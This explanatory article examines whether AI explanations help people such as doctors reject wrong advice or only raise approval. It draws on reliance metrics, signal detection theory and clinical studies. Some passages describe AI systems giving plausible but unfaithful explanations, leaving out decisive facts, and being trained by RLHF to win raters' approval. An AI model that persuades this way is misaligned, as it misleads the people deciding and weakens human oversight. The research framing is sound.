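# AI explanations that support human judgment and AI explanations that only win approval

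## What separates an explanation that informs from one that only wins approval?

Many AI systems now give reasons with their advice. A loan officer might see a predicted default with the figures behind it, and a clinician might see a suggested drug with a paragraph on why it suits the patient. In medicine, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is called clinical decision support, and clinicians remain free to ignore its advice. The system's proposed answer or course of action is the recommendation, and the accompanying text, chart or list of factors is the explanation. An explanation can help a person use the advice well or only make them more likely to agree, and a single decision seldom shows which has happened.

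A doctor treating a man for major depression might use software that recommends mirtazapine, an antidepressant that tends to make people sleepy and hungry. The software's explanation mentions that the patient sleeps badly and has lost weight, and the doctor finds it sensible and writes the prescription. The explanation may have drawn her attention to the weight loss, which she had missed. She may have already settled on mirtazapine before she opened the software. Or she may have been running late and would have accepted an equally well-written explanation for a drug that would have harmed him. In each case, the log of the visit shows only that she accepted the recommendation.

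Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, put a situation much like this one to 220 clinicians. The clinicians read short patient cases and chose a treatment, sometimes alone and sometimes with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. To score the choices the researchers needed a ground truth, meaning an answer that the evaluator treats as correct, and they used the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Measured that way, the recommendations did not significantly improve on the choices that clinicians made by themselves. Without a ground truth the researchers would have had only the approval rate, which is the share of recommendations that people accept, whether or not the recommendations are right. (Ground truth has its own weakness here. Experts can agree on a mistake,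 and nobody finds out how a patient would have fared on the drug he did not get.)

An informative explanation makes people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, while a persuasive one makes them more likely to accept both. Both definitions depend on how the explanation affects decisions, so an explanation can be persuasive without pushy wording or any intent to persuade. A hypothetical example shows how far the approval rate can mislead. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and that refusing a wrong one counts as a sound decision.

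| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Approval rate | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 13 | 85% | 79 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |

A hospital that chose its software by approval rate would buy the persuasive version, although the informative one leads to far fewer errors. The persuasive version is better than no explanation, but only because most of the advice in the example is good. With 20 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones, the same rise of 15 percentage points in both columns would reduce sound decisions from 55 to 46.

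### Three decisions the doctor did not make

Judging whether the explanation helped requires comparing what the doctor did with what she would have done in other circumstances. "Counterfactual human judgment" is a natural name for the latter, but the term can mean several things that don't always coincide.

A doctor's own judgment can mean the decision she would have made without the AI system. Researchers can estimate this by asking for a decision before showing the AI's recommendation. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants judged each candidate once unaided and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned a small sum for every correct answer at both steps. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. It does not show whether the change was for the better, since a doctor who abandons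 a poor first idea for a good recommendation has also departed from her unaided judgment. Asking first also affects how people use the explanation, because someone who has already committed to an answer can no longer use it to avoid thinking the case through, whereas a doctor in a clinic may see the software's answer before she has formed her own.

Another comparison is with the decision the doctor would have made had the recommendation been wrong, and whether she would have noticed the error and refused. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter replying to Jacobs and colleagues, McCradden (2021) considered it of the utmost importance that clinicians can recognise and reject errors, because patients vary and medical knowledge keeps changing, so even the best system will sometimes be wrong. This comparison is the one that experiments can test most directly. The researcher includes cases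 in which the recommendation is wrong, randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not, and counts refusals on the wrong cases and acceptances on the right ones. (Separate measures exist for people who switch to a right answer and people who keep one.) One doctor can't see the same patient afresh under both conditions, so the result describes groups of decisions rather than the one prescription in the log. It still bears on exactly what the definitions above require, so it is the main test from here on.

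The most demanding meaning is the decision the doctor would make if she knew everything the system knows and had time to think. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this as Google DeepMind's aim for human oversight of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The aim is for a person's feedback on an AI output to be as good as it would be if that person "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". It was written with superhuman systems in mind, whose reasons a person would not grasp by default, but it applies easily enough to prescriptions. The doctor would know which entries in the record and which findings about the drug had moved the software toward mirtazapine,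 and she would have as long as she needed to think about the decision.

*Approval directed agents*, an earlier Arbital essay on how artificial agents might choose what to do, sets a weaker standard. It describes an agent that estimates the rating a person would give each possible action "if he considered it at length" and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This condition gives the person time to think but does not specify what he knows. A person can think for hours about a one-sided brief and still come to the wrong conclusion.

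No experiment can reproduce a fully informed decision, but researchers can approximate one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few doubtful lines that a person could judge quickly. In medicine, a panel of specialists with the patient's whole file is a more modest approximation. The fully informed decision is best treated as an ideal that explanations should bring people closer to, while researchers can directly count how often people reject wrong advice.

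### Where the distinction comes from

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished explanations that promote an item from explanations that let a person estimate its quality. They were studying recommender systems, the software that suggests books or films to customers. Earlier researchers had asked which explanations made people most willing to take the suggested item. In Bilgic and Mooney's test, a person rates an item based on the explanation, then rates it again after getting to know the item itself. If the rating falls, the explanation oversold the item, and if it rises, the explanation undersold it. An average difference of zero is not quite enough, since overselling one book can cancel out underselling another. The items people rate high beforehand should also be the ones they rate high afterwards.

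The method works because a reader eventually finds out whether she likes the book. A doctor may never find out whether another drug would have worked better, so studies of medical advice need ground truth from an outside source. Recommender researchers kept the distinction between persuading and informing. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff later listed seven goals for explanations, with persuasiveness (convincing people to consider an item) and effectiveness (helping them choose well) as separate goals.

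*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) raises a related worry about machine learning in general. It contrasts descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, with persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. For example, if a designer fits a 40-level decision tree to a model's behaviour and then cuts it to 10 levels so that people can follow it, the tree becomes more persuasive in Herman's sense. This sense of "persuasive" is broader than the definition above. The shortened tree may well help a doctor spot errors, which would make it informative even though it matches the model less closely.

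Researchers often evaluate explanations by showing them to people and measuring trust or understanding. Herman argues that this can reward the wrong explanations, because people trust a model more, and feel they understand it better, when it fits what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher by matching them, even as it describes the model less accurately. Journals then publish the highest-scoring methods, other researchers build on them, and the bias accumulates without anyone choosing it. Herman ran no experiment for this position paper, so it gives a reason to suspect the bias but doesn't estimate its size.

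### Convincing, faithful and informative

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), building partly on Herman, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the system's output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train a separate component to write explanations in the style of human ones, and the result will read well even though nothing ties it to the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more narrowly,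 as how well an explanation convinces the reader of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies texts and explains each answer by highlighting the words that supposedly mattered. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Every one of these explanations is false, yet users will do better with them, because a highlighted comma looks silly and warns them that the answer may be wrong. A faithful explanation can also be useless. A complete printout of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient would learn nothing from it about whether to prescribe mirtazapine.

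The imaginary users benefit because the explanations look better when the answers are better. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any such correlation, however small, will improve people's performance. But the correlation is fragile, because someone who tries to make every explanation look good will remove the silly commas, and users will lose that warning of a worse answer.

Developers train AI systems toward what people judge to be good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, which is a program that generates text, produces several responses, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a human would give. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Whether a response is correct affects training only as far as the raters can recognise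 it. The reward model can also learn to reward features that have little to do with quality; Shah and colleagues mention a documented tendency to reward longer responses. They also see a risk in using AI to help the raters, because a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer along with a persuasive explanation might come to defer every time. Experiments on training are needed to settle whether RLHF produces persuasive systems in practice.

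### True statements and right answers

A persuasive explanation need not contain anything false. Suppose the man with depression had taken mirtazapine two years earlier and stopped because he could not stay awake at work. Every sentence in the software's paragraph about poor sleep and lost weight would still be accurate, but the paragraph would leave out the fact most likely to make the doctor reject the recommendation.

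Emphasis can also sway people's choices even when the facts stay nearly the same. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from four options that matched their stated preferences. Two of the four had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate. When the explanations did not mention this attribute, 51% of people chose one of the greener two, about what chance would give. A plain mention raised the figure to 54%, a difference too small to tell from chance. When the explanations dwelt on the benefit, such as less landfill waste or a cleaner future, it reached 69%. An AI judge checked the sustainability statements against the verified attributes and found support for 99.2% of them.

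Some of these people may have been learning, since a traveller who has never heard of Green Key finds out from the longer wording what the certificate is for. The experiment cannot rule this out, because there was no correct hotel against which to score anyone's choice. The rise from 54% to 69% shows that the wording moved people toward an end many would call good, but not that they became better judges of hotels.

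The same caution applies even when people reach the correct answer. If mirtazapine is the right drug and the doctor accepts it because the software's explanation reads well, the patient is no worse off. But the doctor has gained nothing that would help her with the next patient, when the software may be wrong and its explanation just as well written.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied how 320 members of the public used predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant made 20 judgments, either about whether a student had passed a course or about whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also read an explanation that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ detectably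 between the groups, although people followed the predictions more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had none. In an exploratory analysis that needs repeating, the researchers found that explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions by as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some conditions by more. Neutral explanations increased agreement with the predictions more than extremely persuasive ones did, and more than any other style.

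## How can one tell from data whether an explanation informed anyone?

Checking whether people refuse wrong advice means splitting the approval rate in two. Let a1 be the share of right recommendations that people accept, and a0 the share of wrong ones that they accept. If the system is right in a share p of cases, then

approval rate = p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0

Suppose also that each case has only two possible answers, so that anyone who refuses a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer. Then

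accuracy = p × a1 + (1 − p) × (1 − a0)

When someone accepts a wrong recommendation, approval goes up and accuracy goes down. The next table compares two explanations, X and Y, for a system that is right 80% of the time.

| | a1 | a0 | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 72% | 76% |
| Explanation X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 88% | 76% |
| Explanation Y | 0.85 | 0.15 | 71% | 85% |

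Choosing by approval again leads to the wrong explanation, X. Y is the better choice on accuracy, but X still looks harmless by that measure because, in every 100 cases, it gets people to accept 8 more right recommendations and 8 more wrong ones, so accuracy is unchanged. If these are prescriptions, and a harmful drug is worse than a missed good one, X leaves patients worse off.

The approval rate alone does not determine how accurate people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of possible accuracies at each approval rate and finds it widest when approval equals the system's own accuracy, p. In the example, this happens at 80% approval. People might accept all the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones, which gives 100% accuracy, or accept all 20 wrong ones and refuse 20 right ones,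 which gives 60%. Approval, people's accuracy and p are enough to calculate the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, a1 and a0. The first is a1 = (approval + accuracy − (1 − p)) / 2p, and the approval formula then gives a0.

In a real experiment, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The AI's verdict was right for exactly 75% of the listings. Some people saw only this verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or all of these. Accuracy was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with the fullest, which looks like a success for openness. But a1 had risen from 67.8% to 77.4% and a0 from 56.2% to 64.6%, almost exactly what would happen if people simply agreed more often. They scored better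 because the advice was right three times in four. (Accepting all of it would have scored 75%, more than any group managed.)

Written explanations improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points in the same experiment, again with no sign that people had become better at spotting errors. People rejected 40.0% of wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues calculate that their study could reliably detect accuracy differences of 3.7 points or more between the pooled groups, so the data can't exclude a small effect on people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

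### Asking for an answer before the advice

A high a1 can also come from people who would have chosen the right answer anyway, like the doctor who had settled on mirtazapine before she opened the software. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by taking an answer both before and after the advice. They calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
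- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Both measures would be 1 for someone with perfect judgment about the advice. They exclude cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice, because an unchanged answer in those cases doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

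Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures by having 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it. RSR hardly differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the highlighting did more than make people agree with the AI, since RSR should have fallen if that were its only effect.

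People in the control group switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and almost as often (28%) when the advice was wrong. Their RSR of 72% therefore mostly reflects stubbornness rather than vigilance. With highlighting, people switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but the improvement is uncertain because each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points.

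Judging by RSR alone would have been a worse mistake in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 46 laypeople diagnosed a common cold, influenza or dengue from lists of symptoms, with advice from two AI models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. Average RSR was 0.75 with the skewed model and 0.58 with the balanced one, which alone could suggest that people had become more alert to the skewed model's errors. But RAIR was only 0.12 with the skewed model, against 0.55 with the balanced one, because people had largely stopped following the skewed model's advice, even when it was right.

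*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the opposite pattern. Explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. This would be expected if the examples mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI, although the confidence intervals are wide (1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in RSR).

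RAIR and RSR don't count cases in which the AI agrees with a person's mistake. If a doctor wrongly suspects influenza and the software agrees and gives a fluent explanation, she may stop looking for other causes. A person's first answer may also be less independent of the AI than the method assumes. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, people chose dengue more and more often over repeated trials with the skewed model, even before they saw its advice for each patient.

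### Better discrimination or a lower bar

Psychologists have a standard tool for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. In signal detection theory, each recommendation gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person sets a bar, which the theory calls the criterion, and accepts whatever comes out above it. Under the usual assumption that impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

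d′ = z(a1) − z(a0)

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Lowering the bar raises a1 and a0 together and leaves d′ alone. A higher d′ means that the person discriminates better.

In the worked example, d′ is 1.09 without an explanation, 0.44 with X and 2.07 with Y. So X made people worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, even though accuracy stayed at 76%. With X, they accepted 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones. If X had only made them more willing to accept any recommendation, then at the same 90% they would have accepted 57% of wrong ones, and accuracy would have risen to 80.5%. The same calculation on the used-car results gives a d′ of 0.31 for the barest display and 0.38 for the fullest, both poor.

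Where the bar ought to be depends on how often the system is right and on what mistakes cost. The best rule is to accept a recommendation when the impression it makes is at least k times as likely to come from a right recommendation as from a wrong one, where

k = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of refusing right advice)

When p is 0.8 and both errors do equal harm, k, the bar for accepting advice, is 0.25, so people should accept even somewhat doubtful advice. If accepting a wrong drug does four times the harm of refusing a right one, k rises to 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes ways to test how well people check AI work, therefore treats over-reliance as setting that bar too low for the stakes.

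The theory also fits cases where the person and the AI at first disagree. RAIR is then the rate of accepting right advice, and 1 − RSR is the rate of accepting wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, four of them from medical diagnosis. When the advice contradicted them, people accepted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong, a small difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that people distinguish right advice from wrong too poorly and take too little advice overall.

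Counting accepted errors has drawn a more basic objection. A doctor who follows advice that is right 95% of the time may have made a sensible choice even in the case where it turns out wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual counts mix up misjudging how reliable the system is with failing to see which cases it gets wrong. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and sides with whichever is likelier to be right. Let R be this ideal decision-maker's expected score, B the score people actually get, and Rm the best score anyone could get while siding with the AI exactly as often as those people did. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the score from always following the better of the two, person or AI. Then

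reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from agreeing with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from agreeing with it in the wrong cases. An explanation that only makes people agree more can reduce reliance loss if they had been too sceptical, but an informative one should reduce discrimination loss. Estimating R and Rm takes more data and assumptions than counting refusals.

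### What an explanation could be worth

Sometimes an explanation fails because there was little for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compare the effect of an explanation with the most that any explanation could achieve on the same task. They first assign a score to every outcome. In their medical example a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. They then define several expected scores:

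- R(∅) is the best score possible for someone who knows how common the disease is but nothing about the patient.
- R(X) is the best score possible with all the information in the case.
- R(H) is the best score possible for someone who sees only what a human decided without the explanation.
- B and B(no explanation) are the scores people actually get with the explanation and without it.

The value of an explanation then comes in three forms.

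| Value | Formula | What a low figure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | That telling cases apart could improve decisions much |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | That the case holds much useful information which people's decisions don't already reflect |
| Behavioural | B − B(no explanation) | That this explanation improved these people's decisions much |

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already knows how every finding bears on the outcome. Explanations can help only because people don't use all the information in a case on their own. The theoretic value is therefore worth checking before anyone recruits participants. In the biopsy example, which draws on hospital records and chest X-rays, it is about 0.12, roughly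 a quarter of the R(∅) score, so there is some room for an explanation to help.

The behavioural value is the average effect in a randomised experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people were doing worse than R(∅) to begin with. In that case, telling them how common the disease is would also have helped. In the worked example, with one point for each right answer, X has a behavioural value of zero and Y has a behavioural value of 0.09.

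Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by 2 percentage points or less. The framework would have predicted this, because most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. In the second, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI improved accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting words at random improved it by 7. Random highlights can't have informed anyone about a review. They may have made people more willing to follow the AI on a task where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time in the data that Berger and colleagues used. A positive behavioural value could therefore come solely from people agreeing with the AI more often.

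### Trust, satisfaction and the feeling of understanding

It is much easier to ask people what they think of an explanation than to measure whether it informed them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's answers are a good guide. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Each person saw two kinds of explanation. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals the AI had classed as similar.

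People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 versus 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the list. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both. When the AI was right, the type of explanation made little difference to their answers. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% with the list. Choosing an explanation by trust or preference would therefore have let more errors through, and ratings of understanding would not have helped. Buçinca and colleagues found the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

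A different group predicted what the AI would decide, which is an easier test to run. (A related measure, counterfactual simulatability, concerns what the system would do if the input changed.) People were correct 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, and this time they preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. The likely reason is that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim it.

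Trust ratings also failed to pick up the effect of highlighting in the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even with a perfect correlation, the questionnaire would have predicted only people's approval of the advice, not whether an explanation had informed them.

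Practice has improved in at least part of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Thirteen measured how often people accepted wrong advice, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Most also collected ratings such as confidence or trust, which Raees and Papangelis consider useful for learning about people's experience but not for judging whether they relied on the AI appropriately. The review probably overstates how common reliance measures are in the field, since it excluded studies that measured only trust, accuracy or agreement. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about doctors.

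### Too few wrong recommendations

All the measures that separate informing from persuading depend on cases where the advice is wrong, and a good system produces few of them. If the software is right 80% of the time, 100 decisions include about 20 wrong recommendations. If people accept 8 of those 20, the estimate of a0, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, is 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a0 from 40% to 30%, a researcher needs about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group, which means 1,750 decisions per group overall. If the software is right 95% of the time, that total rises to 7,000. RSR requires even more decisions because it uses only the wrong recommendations that contradict a right first answer, which were 13% of all cases in the data of Berger and colleagues.

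Small counts can make d′ infinite. If a doctor sees only four wrong recommendations and rejects them all, for example, her a0 is zero. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, adds half a case to the accepted count and one to the total, so her a0 becomes 0.5 / 5, or 10%. With only four cases, this estimate depends as much on the correction as on her decisions.

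Recruiting more people does not fully solve the problem if they all judge the same few cases. In the used-car experiment, each person saw four listings with wrong advice, drawn from a pool of only 16. Beyond what chance would produce, accuracy varied considerably between listings but hardly at all between people, so a different set of 16 listings might have given a noticeably different a0.

Researchers often make up for the shortage of AI errors by including more cases where the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right 86% of the time overall, and von Felten and colleagues also used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. This makes RAIR and RSR much easier to estimate. But people who notice that the AI is wrong half the time have good reason to require stronger evidence before accepting its advice, so they may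 reject wrong advice more often than they would in a clinic where errors are rare.

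## Do explanations help doctors reject wrong recommendations?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were laypeople judging hotel reviews, meals or used cars. Doctors know far more about the cases they judge, so they might be able to use an explanation to catch an error. For example, a doctor who reads the passage a recommendation is based on could notice that the passage is about a different disease.

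In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries who used CORA, a system that looks up sources before answering clinical questions. A language model first plans a search through clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A second language model, Llama-4 Scout, receives the ten most relevant passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. These citations serve as the explanation, since physicians can check the answer against them.

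Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support that answer. They could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers told them to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought CORA was right, and hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings. Nobody told the physicians which of CORA's answers were wrong.

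Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed level and 1 got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong first answers and gave up 23 right ones. When CORA contradicted them, they adopted 64% of its right answers (RAIR 64.3%) and abandoned their own right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong (RSR 64.6%). The corresponding figures in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled were 34% and 20%, so the physicians using CORA were more willing to change their minds and somewhat better at knowing when to.

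The picture changes when the decisions are split by how physicians rated the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw support for a CORA answer that contradicted theirs, they accepted it in 77% of cases where it was right and 65% where it was wrong. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.34. When they saw no support, they accepted 34% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.99. Physicians were therefore more willing to accept CORA's answer when they saw support for it, and apparently also worse at judging whether it was right.

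The physicians' ratings of the citations were a useful sign of whether CORA was right. Physicians saw a supporting citation in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right and in 48% of the cases where only the physician was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

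These results don't show that the citations caused physicians to switch to CORA's answer. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians rated how well the citations supported CORA's answer after seeing it, and a physician who already doubted her first choice may have been readier both to find support in a passage and to switch. In the abstract, the researchers write that perceived support "increased" the adoption of correct advice, which is a stronger claim than the design allows. Later in the paper, they describe their estimates of harmful reliance as "imprecise and observational".

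The figures on resistance to wrong advice also come from few decisions, 23 with perceived support and 25 without. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be much smaller than 57 points.

Neither measure captures all of the harm. Physicians' first answers were wrong in 215 decisions, and CORA was also wrong in 44 of these. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers, all among the 171 decisions where CORA was right, so none of the 44 ended in a right answer. The published counts don't show whether CORA reinforced the physicians' original mistakes in those 44 decisions or led them to different ones. CORA was wrong in 92 of all 736 decisions (12.5%), so a physician who always accepted its answer would have scored 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% that physicians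 achieved by choosing for themselves.

Every physician in the study saw citations, so there is no way to tell whether the citations improved accuracy. Some of the improvement may not be due to CORA at all, since every physician also got a second look at each question. Measuring an explanation's effect requires a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation.

### Reasons written by language models

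In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image for each, and typed the diagnosis in their own words.

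The standard output named a diagnosis and gave little or no reasoning. The second kind was a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible conditions, each with a short justification. The third was a chain of thought, in which the model wrote out its reasoning step by step before concluding. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in place.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning made it easier to judge whether GPT-4 was right, and so to follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice support the claim about following correct advice better than the claim about overriding wrong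 advice. The ranges below cover cases where the explanation was sound and cases where it contained errors.

| | GPT-4 right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a standard output whose brief explanation was also wrong. The data therefore don't show that the reasoning protects against error better than the standard output does. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much more often with the list, which seems to have been the unusual format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give a false sense of completeness, so that a radiologist stops looking for a sixth.

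The groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. One case in 20 is 5 percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. After the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage over the standard output (P = 0.016). They found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but this removed the cases in which the choice of output mattered most.

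There were few wrong recommendations here as well. Each radiologist in the step-by-step group saw four, or roughly 100 decisions across the group if the groups were of equal size. With so few, a real difference of 10 percentage points in how often radiologists followed wrong advice could easily have gone undetected. The experiment does show that a written explanation can come with better diagnoses, and that radiologists rejected wrong advice about 70% of the time with or without detailed reasons.

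It is unclear how closely the radiologists read GPT-4's reasoning. When its diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw the step-by-step version followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was flawed. Helpfulness ratings don't clarify this either, because they were similar for all three outputs.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 153 primary care doctors. Each doctor looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The AI's predictions were right about 79% of the time.

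The task was so hard that, without the AI, the doctors' first-listed diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. AI help added 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, and smallest with the written explanation, at 17.7. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* that August, says that clinicians performed best with no explanation. But the confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better, so the experiment gives no firm ranking.

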